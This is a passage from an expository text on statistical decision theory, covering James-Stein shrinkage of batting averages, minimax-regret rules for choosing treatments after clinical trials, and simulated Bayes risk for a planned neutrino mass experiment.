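Reporting each X_i as it stands has a risk of k, because each observation contributes its variance of 1. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that this estimator is admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more. Stein had been convinced that it must always be admissible, and he thanked colleagues for talking him out of it. His first proof did not supply a practical replacement. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple one:

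δ_i(X) = (1 − (k − 2)/S) X_i, where S = ‖X‖² = Σ_i X_i².

To find its risk, replace k − 2 by an arbitrary constant c. The error for component i is then (X_i − θ_i) − cX_i/S. Squaring this, adding over the components and taking expectations gives

k − 2c Σ_i E[(X_i − θ_i) X_i/S] + c² E[1/S].

The middle term still contains the unknown means. Stein later published a short way to remove them, using integration by parts. The normal density φ(x − θ) has derivative −(x − θ)φ(x − θ), so for a smooth function g that does not grow too fast,

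∫ (x − θ) g(x) φ(x − θ) dx = ∫ g′(x) φ(x − θ) dx.

In words, the expectation of (X_i − θ_i) times a function of the data equals the expectation of that function's derivative with respect to X_i. The function here is X_i/S, and its derivative is 1/S − 2X_i²/S². Adding the derivatives over all k components gives k/S − 2S/S² = (k − 2)/S. The risk is therefore

k − [2c(k − 2) − c²] E[1/S].

Any c between 0 and 2(k − 2) makes the bracket positive and the risk lower than k, for every possible set of means. The best choice is c = k − 2, which gives the James-Stein estimator and a risk of

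k − (k − 2)² E[1/S].

With one or two means, no positive c makes the bracket positive.

If all the means are zero, S has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and E[1/S] = 1/(k − 2). The risk is then k − (k − 2) = 2 for any number of means, so with 18 means it is 2 instead of 18. The reduction gets smaller as the means move away from zero. Efron and Morris give an upper bound on the risk of k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + Σθ_i²), which for 18 means is about 10.5 if the squared means add up to 18 and 16.7 if they add up to 180. The James-Stein estimator always has the lower risk, but the difference is small when the means are far from the point it shrinks towards.

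Geometry helps to explain why the method needs at least three means. If θ and X are points in k-dimensional space, the noise has one component along the line from the origin to θ and k − 1 components at right angles to it. The sideways noise pushes X further from the origin on average, whichever way it points, so pulling X back in tends to correct for it. Brown and Zhao (2012), in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, show that this consideration alone would suggest c = k − 1 and an improvement even for two means. But noise along the line makes shrinking less effective, because the estimator shrinks too little when this noise pushes X outwards and makes S large, and too much when it pushes X inwards and makes S small. This has the same effect as removing one more dimension, which leaves c = k − 2.

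The proof doesn't depend on the origin, so a statistician can shrink the estimates towards any point fixed in advance. Efron and Morris had no such point, so they used the mean of the data. The deviations X_i − X̄ add up to zero, so only k − 1 of them can vary freely, and the James-Stein constant for them is (k − 1) − 2 = k − 3, which is positive only when there are at least four means. The batting estimates therefore use the factor 15/V = 0.791, where V is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, about 19. If all 18 players were equally good, the total risk would be 3, with 2 from the deviations and 1 from the mean.

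### Learning the prior from the data

The shrinkage factor also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the true means themselves come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A. The Bayes rule under squared error is then

(1 − 1/(A + 1)) X_i.

A statistician who does not know A can estimate it from the data, because under this prior each X_i has variance A + 1, and the expected value of (k − 2)/S is 1/(A + 1). Substituting the estimate into the Bayes rule gives the James-Stein estimator. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data. For the baseball players, 0.791 is an estimate of the share of the variance in the early averages that comes from luck, and the rest comes from differences in ability.

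Estimating the prior adds little to the average risk. With ten means and A = 1, the average risk is 10 for the raw observations, 5 for the Bayes rule and 6 for the James-Stein estimator. The James-Stein estimator also protects against a bad prior. The Bayes rule for A = 1 halves every observation, so its risk is k/4 + Σθ_i²/4. For ten means, this exceeds the risk of the raw observations once the squared means add up to more than 30, and it grows without limit as that sum increases. The James-Stein estimator shrinks less when the observations are widely spread, and its risk never reaches 10.

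When S is smaller than k − 2, the factor 1 − (k − 2)/S is negative, so the estimator turns positive observations into negative estimates. When all 18 true means are zero, this happens about 41% of the time. Setting the factor to zero in those cases gives the positive-part estimator, which dominates the original, so the James-Stein estimator is inadmissible too. Statisticians have since found admissible estimators that dominate the raw observations when there are at least five means. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, think the simple formula can still be reasonable to use, because it is easy to compute and its risk is close to that of the known estimators that dominate it.

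### The total loss and the loss on one player

The theorem guarantees a lower total loss, but not a better estimate for every player. Clemente is the usual example of a player whose estimate gets worse. His shrunken estimate misses by .056 and his raw average by .054, a difference of only .002, and in Efron's untransformed version the shrunken estimate is slightly better. Shrinking makes the estimate for Rodriguez worse by a larger margin. His raw average was only .004 too low, and shrinking raised it by .032, which left the estimate .028 too high.

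For a given player, shrinking reduces the variance of the estimate but adds bias. If the factor is held at 0.791 and the player's true value lies a distance d from the group mean, the expected squared error is about 0.791²d² + 0.209². This exceeds 1, the risk of the raw observation, when d is more than about 1.24, which corresponds to a true batting average above about .350 or below about .190. Clemente's average for the rest of the season was .346, close to the upper threshold.

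The harm can be much larger. Stein considers a large number k of means, all zero except for one that equals √k. With 100 means, the exceptional one is 10. S is then about 200, so the estimator halves everything and estimates the exceptional mean at about 5, with a squared error of about 25 instead of 1. The other 99 squared errors also add up to about 25, so the total is about 50 rather than 100. Efron's chapter has a milder simulated case with ten means, one of them 4 and the others between −0.81 and 1.89. Shrinking lowers the average squared error for each of the other nine, and the total falls from 10.12 to 8.13, but the error for the mean of 4 nearly doubles, from 1.08 to 2.04.

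Efron and Morris limit this harm by capping how far an estimate may move from its observation. With 18 players, shrinking without a cap can raise one player's risk to as much as 4.60. A cap of 0.68 standard deviations lowers that maximum to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the saving in total risk. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, which is nearly perfect. But the cap also applies to Munson, whose early .178 was mostly bad luck. It lowers his estimate from .244 to .218, though his true average was .316. The total squared error for these players rises from 5.01 to about 5.8. No one could tell from the early averages alone that Clemente was a real exception and Munson was not. Anyone who had followed baseball knew from previous seasons that Clemente was exceptional, and using that information to predict his average is a better remedy than the cap.

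A team that only wants to know about Clemente has a different loss, (a_1 − θ_1)², and only one mean to estimate. X_1 is admissible for that loss. As Stein points out, other unknown means cannot make the task easier. The team may still shrink Clemente's average if it has reason to think his ability resembles other players', but that belief, not Stein's theorem, justifies the shrinkage.

The result also depends on how the errors combine. Stein warns that if the loss is the largest of the k errors, little or no improvement over the raw observations may be possible. James and Stein show that a weaker form of shrinkage still helps when the loss levels off as the total squared error increases, so the result does not depend on letting the loss grow without limit, which some people had first suspected. They also state a version for observations that are not normal.

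### Hits and foreign cars

The theorem does not require the estimated quantities to be related, which many people find hard to accept. It seems reasonable to learn about one player from others in the same league, because they have something in common. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example without such a connection, from a 1977 article by Efron and Morris, who add the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Estimating all 19 quantities together still has a lower total risk than estimating them separately.

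Suppose someone samples 45 cars in Chicago and finds that 18, or 40%, are foreign. Applying the Efron-Morris formula to all 19 proportions reduces this estimate to about 31%. If the person instead records that 60% of the cars are domestic, the same formula gives an estimate of about 47% domestic, or 53% foreign. Before the data are seen, the formula has a lower expected total loss than the raw proportions under either way of recording the cars. The choice is arbitrary, but it changes the estimated share of foreign cars by 22 percentage points. It also affects the players' estimates, which move 71% of the way to the group mean when foreign cars are counted and 41% when domestic cars are counted.

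Vassend and colleagues accept this in exchange for a lower total error. They see the choice between minimising error over the whole set and treating each quantity separately as a practical one, so two people with the same evidence may reasonably report different estimates if they choose differently. Perlman and Chaudhuri, whom they cite, are stricter and would shrink only if prior information singles out a point to shrink towards.

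A Bayesian who regards the quantities as unrelated has no reason to combine them, even if the goal is the lowest total loss. With independent priors and separate data, the posterior expected total loss is a sum of one term per quantity, so the best estimate of each uses only its own data and prior. Vassend and colleagues conclude that Stein's result conflicts with treating probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, because using a common prior would mean believing that batting averages and car shares are similar. The conflict seems less serious if the Bayesian has an informative prior for each quantity, because each estimate then moves towards its own prior mean and the Bayesian would not report the raw proportions either.

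The cars example is strange mainly because of its loss function. Adding the squared errors assumes that a worse estimate for Chicago is acceptable if the estimates for the players improve by more. Few people need that total, but a league office that wants good predictions for all its hitters has a use for the total over players. The assumption that the players resemble one another is also plausible.

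### A full season of batting averages

The 1970 example has only 18 players, all with the same number of times at bat. When those numbers differ, it makes sense to shrink the less reliable observations more. Efron and Morris did this with rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate, 29% above what its age distribution would predict, had a standard error of 30 percentage points, and its estimate fell to 3.5%. The estimate for the next city, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and became the highest. There was no way to check these estimates against later data.

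*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) made such a check by using the first three months of the 2005 baseball season to predict the rest. The data covered 567 batters with at least 11 times at bat in the first half, 499 of whom batted often enough in the second half to test the predictions. Brown used a slightly different arcsine transformation and subtracted the squared error expected from luck in the second half. The table shows the remaining error as a fraction of the remaining error for the raw first-half averages. The second column of figures weights each player's squared error by times at bat in the first half.

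| Prediction | Players weighted equally | Weighted by times at bat |
|---|---|---|
| Raw first-half average | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of all batters | 0.852 | 1.120 |
| James-Stein | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| Empirical Bayes, normal prior fitted by maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.607 |
| Empirical Bayes, no assumed shape for the prior | 0.508 | 0.560 |

When all players are weighted equally, predicting the same average for everyone beats using each player's own record. The ranking of the methods depends on the loss, and James-Stein comes first only when regular players are weighted more heavily. The normal empirical Bayes method, a close relative of the one Efron and Morris used for the cities, does worse than the simple mean under equal weights. Brown attributes this to the method's assumption that a player's ability is unrelated to how often he bats. Better hitters bat more, so the fitted prior mostly reflects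 regular players, whose averages are close together. The prior therefore understates differences in ability and pulls almost everyone's prediction to the mean.

The harm is clearest for pitchers, whose job is to throw the ball and who hit .153 in the first half, against .255 for everyone else. Efron's chapter says that methods of this kind always raise the question "Which others?", and here the answer matters more than the choice of formula. Once Brown separates the two groups, predicting the group mean reduces the relative error to 0.378 for non-pitchers and 0.127 for pitchers, and none of the more elaborate methods does significantly better. His simulations suggest that the order among those methods could change from season to season, but they show clearly that the raw average is the worst. He estimates that a non-pitcher would need about a season and a half at bat before his own average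 predicted his future hitting better than the mean of all non-pitchers did.

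## Choosing a treatment after a clinical trial: error rates against expected loss

When a hospital must choose one of two treatments for its patients, errors in the estimated success rates do harm only if they make the worse treatment look better. These estimates come mainly from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments at random. The usual method of choosing a treatment from trial results limits how often certain errors happen. Statistical decision theory also takes into account how much harm each error does, which can change the choice.

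### Two rules for the same trial

Suppose 100 patients receive the standard treatment and 100 receive a new one, and each patient either recovers or does not. A treatment's success rate is the probability that a patient recovers on it.

The first rule is a hypothesis test of the kind Neyman and Pearson developed around 1930. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is no better than the standard one. Adopting the new treatment when the null hypothesis is true is a Type I error, and keeping the standard treatment when the new one is better is a Type II error. By convention, researchers limit the probability of a Type I error to 5%, then make the trial large enough to limit the probability of a Type II error to 10% or 20% at some chosen difference between the treatments. The power of the test is one minus the probability of a Type II error. With 100 patients per arm and success rates near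 one half, a hospital using a one-sided 5% test adopts the new treatment only if at least 12 more patients recovered with it than with the standard one.

The second is the empirical success rule, under which the hospital adopts whichever treatment had more recoveries in the trial, even by one patient, and tosses a coin after a tie.

The success rule and the 5% test are both decision rules, and both are tests. As Manski explains, any rule for choosing between two actions divides the possible data into results that lead to one action and results that lead to the other, which is all a test does. The success rule is a one-sided test with a significance level of about 50%, so the two rules differ in where they put the cut-off. With a 5% test, the probability of a Type II error can approach 95% when the new treatment is only slightly better, and the theory of testing gives no reason why patients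 should prefer that balance of errors.

### Regret is the probability of error times the loss

Let the loss be the share of patients who do not recover. Write p₁ for the success rate of the better treatment, p₂ for that of the worse one, and e for the probability that a hospital following some rule ends up with the worse one. Its expected loss is

(1 − e)(1 − p₁) + e(1 − p₂) = (1 − p₁) + e(p₁ − p₂).

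Someone who knew the success rates would have a loss of 1 − p₁. Subtracting this leaves the regret,

e(p₁ − p₂),

the probability of a wrong choice times the loss from it, as in the batch example.

If the true success rates are 0.5 for the standard treatment and 0.6 for the new one, the observed difference between the arms is approximately normal, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.07. A hospital using the test needs an observed difference of about 0.116 and fails to get it 59% of the time, so its regret is 0.059. Under the success rule, it chooses wrongly only if the observed difference is negative, which happens about 8% of the time, so its regret is 0.008. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of rates.

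| Standard treatment | New treatment | Wrong choice, 5% test | Regret | Wrong choice, success rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 10% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.0003 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 59% | 0.059 | 8% | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 83% | 0.041 | 24% | 0.012 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.9% | 0.0005 | 24% | 0.012 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 8% | 0.008 |

The test does better in the last two rows, where the rates are reversed, so neither rule dominates the other. A hospital using the test almost never adopts a treatment that is 10 points worse, while one using the success rule does so 8% of the time.

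If 100,000 patients await treatment and the recovery rates are 0.5 and 0.6, the success rule loses about 770 recoveries on average and the test loses about 5,900. But the hospital runs one trial and makes one choice, so the actual loss is either zero or 10,000 recoveries.

### The largest regret of each rule

A hospital with no idea which row of the table applies can compare the rules by maximum regret. The observed difference varies most when both success rates are near one half. Its standard deviation is then σ = 1/√(2n) with n patients per arm, or 0.071 with 100. If the new treatment is better by x standard deviations, the regret of the success rule is

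σ x Φ(−x),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is largest at x = 0.75, where it equals 0.170σ, or 0.012. For the test the regret is σ x Φ(1.645 − x), which is largest at x = 1.46 and equals 0.837σ, or 0.059. The rates 0.5 and 0.6 are thus close to the worst case for the test.

In this approximation, no rule has a smaller maximum regret than the success rule. The proof uses the same argument as for the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, with a prior that gives equal weight to the new treatment being 5.3 points better and 5.3 points worse. Under this prior, whichever treatment did better in the trial is more likely to be the better one, so the success rule is the Bayes rule. Its average regret under the prior equals its maximum regret, 0.012, so no other rule can have a lower maximum.

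The economist Jörg Stoye proved in 2009 that the result is exact for yes-or-no outcomes when both arms have the same number of patients. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter showed the same year that, for general comparisons of two treatments, the success rule minimises maximum regret in the limit as trials grow. Manski and Tetenov (2015) rely on both results in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*.

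### What optimality in large samples means

If the new treatment is 10 points better, a hospital with 10,000 patients per arm will almost certainly adopt it under either rule, so the rules look the same in the limit if the difference stays fixed. Statisticians therefore shrink the difference in proportion to 1/√n as n, the number of patients per arm, grows. A difference of 10 points with 100 patients per arm becomes 1 point with 10,000, and the choice remains equally hard. Maximum regret multiplied by √n approaches about 0.12 for the success rule and 0.59 for the test. The local asymptotic minimax criterion ranks procedures by their worst-case risk in this kind of limit.

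Li (2026), in *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk*, points out that statisticians use two versions of the criterion. Both rank a whole sequence of procedures, one for each sample size. If the scaled risk keeps fluctuating as the sample grows, the classical version takes the lowest level to which it keeps returning, and the attainment version takes the highest. Li's example is an estimator of a normal mean that equals the sample mean when the sample size is a power of ten and otherwise adds an error of C/√n. Its scaled risk is 1 at powers of ten and 1 + C² at all other sample sizes. No estimator is better under the classical version, however large C is, but under the attainment version its risk is 1 + C², which can be arbitrarily large.

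Li looks for axioms about how a researcher ranks procedures that lead to one version or the other. The usual proofs of efficiency are compatible with any weighted average of the two, even if the weights differ from one procedure to the next. But rankings with differing weights can violate monotonicity, which requires that a procedure never rank below one with higher risk everywhere. Once the weights are the same for every procedure, the choice between versions depends on whether the researcher likes hedging. For example, one estimator might do well at even sample sizes and badly at odd ones, while a second does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a middling risk at every sample size. The classical version ranks the coin toss below both estimators, while the attainment version ranks it above both. Li finds it reasonable to like the hedge and recommends the attainment version.

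The two versions agree whenever the scaled risk converges as the sample grows. It does for both the success rule and the 5% test, so the axioms don't change the comparison between them. They do show that a claim of large-sample optimality can guarantee little at a given sample size. With 100 patients per arm and yes-or-no outcomes, a hospital can simply calculate the regret.

### How many patients a trial needs

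Manski and Tetenov use maximum regret to choose the size of a trial. They call a rule ε-optimal if its maximum regret is at most ε, and look for the smallest trial that makes such a rule possible. The working paper that preceded their 2016 article *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* gives exact numbers of patients per arm for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Largest acceptable regret | Success rule | One-sided 5% test | One-sided 1% test |
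|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The maximum regret of the 5% test is about five times that of the success rule in a trial of the same size. Maximum regret falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a hospital using the test needs about 25 times as many patients to guarantee the same limit on regret, as Tetenov (2017) notes in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*.

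The surprising result in the bottom row is easy to check. With one patient per arm and a coin toss after a tie, the probability of choosing the worse treatment is (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the difference between the success rates. Regret is Δ(1 − Δ)/2, which peaks at 0.125 when the difference is 50 points and the hospital chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. A regret of 0.15 is a very lax standard, since it permits an average of 15 avoidable failures per 100 patients. Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε equal to the smallest difference that doctors consider clinically meaningful, which researchers already need for a power calculation. That difference was 0.15 in a 1993 trial of blood pressure treatments and 0.05 in a study of an ointment against infection. These are differences worth detecting, but a hospital may well want a much smaller average loss. Tetenov also mentions a suspicion that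 researchers often pick the difference to justify a sample size they had already settled on for other reasons.

A conventional power calculation does not give the maximum regret. Researchers using a one-sided 5% test need 309 patients per arm to detect a difference of 10 points with 80% power. At that difference the regret is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The maximum regret is 0.034 and occurs at a difference of about 6 points, where a Type II error happens more than half the time. In the same trial, the success rule would have a maximum regret of about 0.007.

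For outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, Manski and Tetenov use Wassily Hoeffding's inequality to show that the worse treatment looks at least as good as the better one with probability at most exp(−nΔ²). Regret is then at most Δ exp(−nΔ²), which is largest at Δ = 1/√(2n) and gives the bound 1/√(2en), or about 0.43/√n. This bound is cautious. It requires 1,840 patients per arm, while exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires 145. A related bound covers more than two treatments. For the blood pressure trial, which had seven arms of 178 to 188 patients each, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.15 with only 81 patients per arm.

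### A melanoma trial with a side effect in the loss

The MSLT-II trial compared two ways of managing melanoma, a skin cancer, after a biopsy had found it in a lymph node. Surgeons removed the remaining nearby nodes in 971 patients and monitored them by ultrasound in 968. Removal can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, while monitoring has negligible side effects. The investigators had planned for about 1,925 patients, which would give the trial 83% power to detect a 5-percentage-point difference in three-year survival from melanoma.

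*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) recalculates the sample size to account for the side effect. A patient's welfare is 1 for surviving three years and 0 otherwise, minus 0.2 for lymphedema, a figure based on a study of patients' preferences. Surgery is better only if it raises the survival rate by more than 0.2 times the probability of lymphedema. If a quarter of patients developed lymphedema, surgery would have to save more than five additional patients in every hundred. The success rule compares average welfare in the two arms instead of survival.

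The article sets the acceptable regret at 0.0085 by multiplying the investigators' 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference by the difference itself (0.17 × 0.05). With that limit, 244 patients per arm are enough. Without lymphedema as a side effect, the normal approximation gives about 200 per arm. Lymphedema raises the number because it makes welfare vary more between patients.

The investigators accepted a regret of 0.0085 only at a difference of 5 points, but the article applies that limit to every possible difference, which is a stricter standard. If one ignores side effects and allows any survival rates, a two-sided 5% test with 968 patients per arm has a maximum regret of about 0.023. So a hospital following the success rule after a trial a quarter of the size would have a lower maximum regret. However, a smaller trial provides less information about rare harms, which matter to patients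 but are not included in this loss function.

### Trials of COVID-19 drugs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to choose treatments based on small trials. One trial gave 100 patients with severe disease standard care alone and 99 others standard care plus the antiviral combination lopinavir-ritonavir. Patients given the drugs had lower mortality and improved sooner, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the investigators reported no benefit beyond standard care.

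Manski and Tetenov (2021), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Drugs*, calculate how often doctors would choose the worse treatment after a trial of this design, and the expected loss. Suppose that 25% of patients die under standard care. If the drugs lowered that to 20%, doctors using a two-sided 5% test would stay with standard care after 86.8% of trials, for an expected loss of 0.043. Doctors using the success rule would stay with it after 21.2% of trials, for an expected loss of 0.011. If the drugs raised mortality to 30%, doctors using the test would adopt them after only 0.3% of trials. Over all possible mortality rates, the maximum regret is 0.071 for the test and 0.012 for the success rule. Reducing the test's maximum regret to 0.0115 would require 4,000 patients per arm.

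The difference remains when a trial compares several drugs. Manski and Tetenov consider a trial modelled on the British Recovery trial, with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four drugs. Mortality is 25% under standard care and 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% under the four drugs. Doctors who use a test that corrects for the number of comparisons choose the best drug 70.6% of the time, standard care 25.7% of the time and the second-best drug 3.8% of the time. The expected loss is 0.0275. Under the success rule, they choose the best drug 93% of the time and the second-best 7% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.0035.

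None of this shows that lopinavir-ritonavir worked, and the Recovery trial of about 5,000 patients found in 2020 that it did not reduce deaths. Doctors who had adopted it after the small trial would have increased mortality little, if at all, but they would have exposed patients to side effects without benefit. A calculation based on deaths alone leaves out that loss.

### Reasons to favour the standard treatment

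The success rule treats the two errors alike. A hospital may have grounds not to, for example if the harm from a new treatment is harder to reverse. Suppose that it gives K times as much weight to the loss from wrongly adopting the new treatment as to an equal loss from wrongly keeping the old one, and that it adopts the new one if the observed difference exceeds t standard deviations. Let G(t) be the largest value of x Φ(t − x) over positive x. The maximum regret is then σG(t) when the new treatment is better and KσG(−t) when it is worse. Raising the cut-off increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where

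G(t) = K G(−t).

With K = 1 the cut-off is zero, which is the success rule. With K = 5 it is 0.6 standard deviations. In a trial with 100 patients per arm, the hospital should then adopt the new treatment if it produced at least five more recoveries than the old one, which amounts to a test at the 27% level. The 5% test's cut-off of 1.645 is right when K is about 102. Unequal losses can therefore justify a test, but the conventional 5% level is justified only if the hospital gives a patient harmed by wrongly adopting a treatment about a hundred times as much weight as one harmed by wrongly keeping the old one.

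Switching costs, such as retraining staff, call for a different adjustment. If these costs are equivalent to two recoveries per hundred patients, the new treatment is worth adopting only if its recovery rate is more than 2 percentage points higher, and the natural rule is to require an observed difference of 2 points. A significance test is a poor substitute because its cut-off changes with the sample size. The cut-off is 11.6 points with 100 patients per arm, which is far too high, and 1.2 points with 10,000 per arm, which is too low.

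Prior knowledge can also justify caution. If only one new treatment in eight is 10 points better than the standard and the rest are 10 points worse, the 5% test and the success rule have almost the same average regret, about 0.0075. If the share of good treatments is smaller, the test has the lower average regret. A Bayesian who knew the share was one in eight would instead use a cut-off of about 4.8 points, which lowers the average regret to about 0.004. Manski and Tetenov accept that a risk-averse doctor might favour standard care when it is known to work well, but they reject that argument for treatment choices early in the pandemic, when nobody knew how good standard care was.

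The best case for a strict test comes from drug regulation, which Manski and Tetenov exclude from their analysis. A regulator's rule affects which drugs firms submit. Suppose a trial costs a firm 10 million dollars and approval is worth 100 million. A drug no better than the existing one passes a 5% test one time in twenty, so the firm expects to earn only 5 million from the trial and does not run it. Under the success rule, the drug would pass half the time, so the trial would be worth running. This reasoning does not justify 5% in particular, because the limit needed to deter the firm depends on the value of approval. If approval were worth a billion dollars, the firm would expect to earn 50 million from testing the same drug at 5%, and the regulator would need a limit below 1% to deter it.

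The published report may limit which rule a doctor can use. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, observes that decision makers often see only the researchers' conclusions and not the data. A doctor who reads that a drug had "no significant effect" cannot apply the success rule without the average outcomes. A report of significance alone can also leave out information relevant to the choice. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, a case study, reduced the sample of a completed trial and found that the difference in the main outcome was more often insignificant, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. That treatment saved money as well as improving health, so the choice was easier than most.

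### Patients whom the trial does not represent

The calculations so far assume that the patients in the trial resemble those whom the hospital will treat. Suppose instead that 20% of patients would never agree to join a trial, and that an enormous trial finds success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 among the rest. If nothing limits how the refusers respond, the new treatment's advantage among them could be anything from −1 to 1. Its advantage over all patients then lies between

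0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28.

Econometricians call such a quantity partially identified because the data and assumptions confine it to a range rather than a single value. A test on the trial data would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, even though the new treatment might be worse overall.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, connects this problem with what philosophers call inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Carl Hempel recognised that rules for accepting hypotheses make no sense until someone assigns values to the possible outcomes. Manski objects that Hempel and his successors still assumed that a scientist must either accept or reject. A hospital can choose how to treat its patients without first deciding whether the new treatment is better. Adopting the new treatment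 for everyone has a maximum regret of 0.12 and keeping the old one has a maximum regret of 0.28, so minimax regret favours adoption. If the hospital may divide its patients at random, giving 70% of them the new treatment lowers the maximum regret to 0.084.

Manski writes that philosophers of science and statisticians who study tests have failed to recognise this possibility. That claim seems too strong about statisticians, since Wald's decision rules never required a conclusion about θ. But the example shows why the possibility matters most when more data of the same kind cannot settle the question.

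Stronger assumptions can settle the choice. If the new treatment changes the refusers' success rate by at most 30 percentage points in either direction, its overall advantage lies between 0.02 and 0.14, so adopting it is right anywhere in that range. But under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Whether the 30-point limit is believable depends on the patients who refuse, and enrolling more volunteers would provide no information about them.

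## Deciding what a planned neutrino experiment may report: expected loss by simulation

A hospital comparing two treatments on yes-or-no outcomes can calculate a rule's regret from a formula, but physicists can't do this when planning an experiment with seven unknown quantities and more than 100 million recorded events a year. They can instead estimate a rule's expected loss by simulating the experiment many times, applying the rule to each simulated data set and averaging the losses. In *Bayesian Analysis of a Future Beta Decay Experiment's Sensitivity to Neutrino Mass*, Ashtari Esfahani, Betancourt and colleagues (2020) did this for a planned measurement of the neutrino's mass, to find out what the experimenters could report and how often they would be wrong.

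### Neutrino masses and the possible reports

Neutrinos are very light particles with three possible masses, m₁, m₂ and m₃. Experiments that detect neutrinos changing from one type to another have measured the differences between the squared masses, but not the masses themselves, and have shown that at least two masses are above zero. When the study appeared, physicists also did not know whether the ordering was normal (m₁ < m₂ < m₃) or inverted (m₃ < m₁ < m₂). The decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, provides evidence on both questions. Each decay releases an electron and a neutrino, which share a nearly fixed amount of energy. A heavier neutrino leaves less energy for the electron, which lowers the electrons' maximum energy and changes the shape of their energy spectrum just below it. Only about two in ten trillion decays produce an electron within one electronvolt (eV) of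 the maximum, where the eV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.

The experiment mainly measures a weighted average of the three masses,

m = √(Σ_i |U_i|² m_i²),

where |U_i|² is the share of mass state i in the type of neutrino that accompanies an electron. The design comes from the Project 8 collaboration, which infers an electron's energy from the frequency at which it circles in a magnetic field. A model configuration consists of a value for m and for six other quantities, and each has a prior.

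| Unknown quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Neutrino mass m | 1% probability below 0.008 eV, 10% above 1.1 eV |
| Maximum electron energy if the neutrino had no mass | 18,563.25 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.07 eV |
| Blurring of energies by the motion of the atoms | About 0.02 eV |
| Blurring of energies by the instrument | About 0.05 eV |
| Lowest energy included in the analysis | About 10 eV below the maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV |
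| Tritium atoms observed | Most likely 10¹⁹ |
| Background events per second in each 1 eV range | Most likely 10⁻¹² |

The experimenters can report an interval for the mass, claim that the mass is above zero, or claim one of the two orderings. They can also decline to make a claim.

### Estimating the expected loss

Betancourt sets out the general procedure, which works for any model that a computer can simulate:

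1. Draw a configuration θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set y from the process that θ describes.
3. Compute the posterior from y, as if θ were unknown.
4. Apply the decision rule δ to get an action.
5. Score the action against the θ drawn in the first step, giving L(δ(y), θ).
6. Repeat the first five steps N times and average the losses.

The average estimates the Bayes risk r(π, δ) because the first two steps draw configurations from the prior and data sets from the model. For mass intervals, the team used a loss of 0 if the interval contained the true mass and 1 if it did not. The average loss is then the share of intervals that miss the true mass, and one minus that share is the coverage.

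The team simulated 220 data sets, each representing a year of measurement. The 90% intervals had a median width of 0.0071 eV and a mean width of 0.0112 eV, and they contained the true mass in 90.0% of simulations, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95% intervals had a mean width of 0.0133 eV and contained the true mass in 93.2% of simulations, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Because small masses are harder to measure, the mean width of the 90% interval rises from about 0.005 eV for masses above 0.5 eV to nearly 0.04 eV for very small ones. If physicists ruled out the larger masses, the team would have to recompute the overall mean width with more weight on the small ones.

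The coverage is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that the same prior and model generate the data and analyse them. After any data set, a 90% interval contains the true mass with posterior probability 0.9, so averaging over all data sets gives

P(interval contains m) = Σ_y p(y) × 0.9 = 0.9.

This would be true even if the instrument recorded only noise, though the intervals would then be very wide. The simulation can test the software and the effect of any difference between the two models. Here the models differed because the team simulated spectra with several corrections from atomic physics that the faster analysis model leaves out. The coverage of 90.0% suggests that leaving them out does little harm.

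A loss that counts only misses also cannot determine how wide the interval should be, since an interval from zero to infinity never misses. Suppose that each eV of width adds a loss of k. The posterior expected loss of an interval is then

k × width + 1 − P(interval contains m | y).

Extending the interval by a short length ε adds kε to the first term and lowers the probability of a miss by ε times the posterior density there. The best interval therefore covers the masses whose posterior density exceeds k. This is called a highest-density interval, and it is the kind the team used. Moving from 90% to 95% credibility adds 0.0021 eV to the mean width and should prevent five misses per hundred experiments, so it lowers the expected loss if k is below about 24 per eV.

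### The average and the worst case

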